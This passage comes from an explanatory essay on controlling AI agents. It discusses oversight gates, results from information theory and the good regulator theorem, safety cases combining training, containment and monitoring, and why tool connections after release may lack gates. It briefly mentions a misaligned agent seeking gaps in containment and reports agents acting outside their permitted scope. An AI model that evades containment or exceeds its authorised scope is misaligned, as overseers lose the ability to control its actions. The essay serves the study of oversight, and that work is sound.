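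A gate that blocks every action is also useless. Overseers have to allow some actions and refuse others, so they need to be able to tell which are safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a related result from information theory, that a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system only by as much as it learns from observing it. If a reviewer can't tell a sound software patch from one with a hidden backdoor, being able to refuse patches is of little use.

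Their survey also covers the *good regulator theorem*, according to which the simplest optimal regulator of a system must behave like a model of that system. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem applies only to optimal control, not to control that is good enough. Overseers who only want to prevent certain failures may therefore need to understand much less than the agent does. Together, these results show that less capable overseers must give up some useful work whenever they can't tell whether it is safe, but not that they must fail.

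### Training, containment and monitoring

Developers use both approaches. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that safety cases should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Alignment training shapes what a model tends to do, containment limits what it can reach, and monitoring gives people the feedback they need to step in.

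Suppose a trained agent attempts something forbidden in one of 1,000 tasks, and containment stops 99% of these attempts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a forbidden action succeeds in one of 100,000 tasks. They may not be independent, because an agent misaligned enough to look for gaps in its containment will probably get past it more often than one that makes random mistakes. Better training therefore makes containment more reliable, though containment still limits the damage when training fails.

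Yampolskiy reports general agreement that containment and off-switches are at best temporary for superintelligent systems, and that developers probably have to build in the right motivation from the start. Containment may work much longer for less capable agents, but it isn't guaranteed to. In 2026, agents at more than one laboratory acted outside their permitted scope.

Shortly before releasing a model to the public, a developer might find that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Supporters of limits could argue that scope should be enforced from outside the model, since training didn't ensure it. Supporters of values could reply that the developer can't enforce limits everywhere the model will be used.

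How much outside limits help depends on who controls the tools. A firm that runs an agent with three tools of its own can put a gate in front of each. After a public release, customers connect the model to their own email, files and bank accounts, and many of these connections will not have a gate. In those cases, the model's own tendency to stay within its task may be the only limit.
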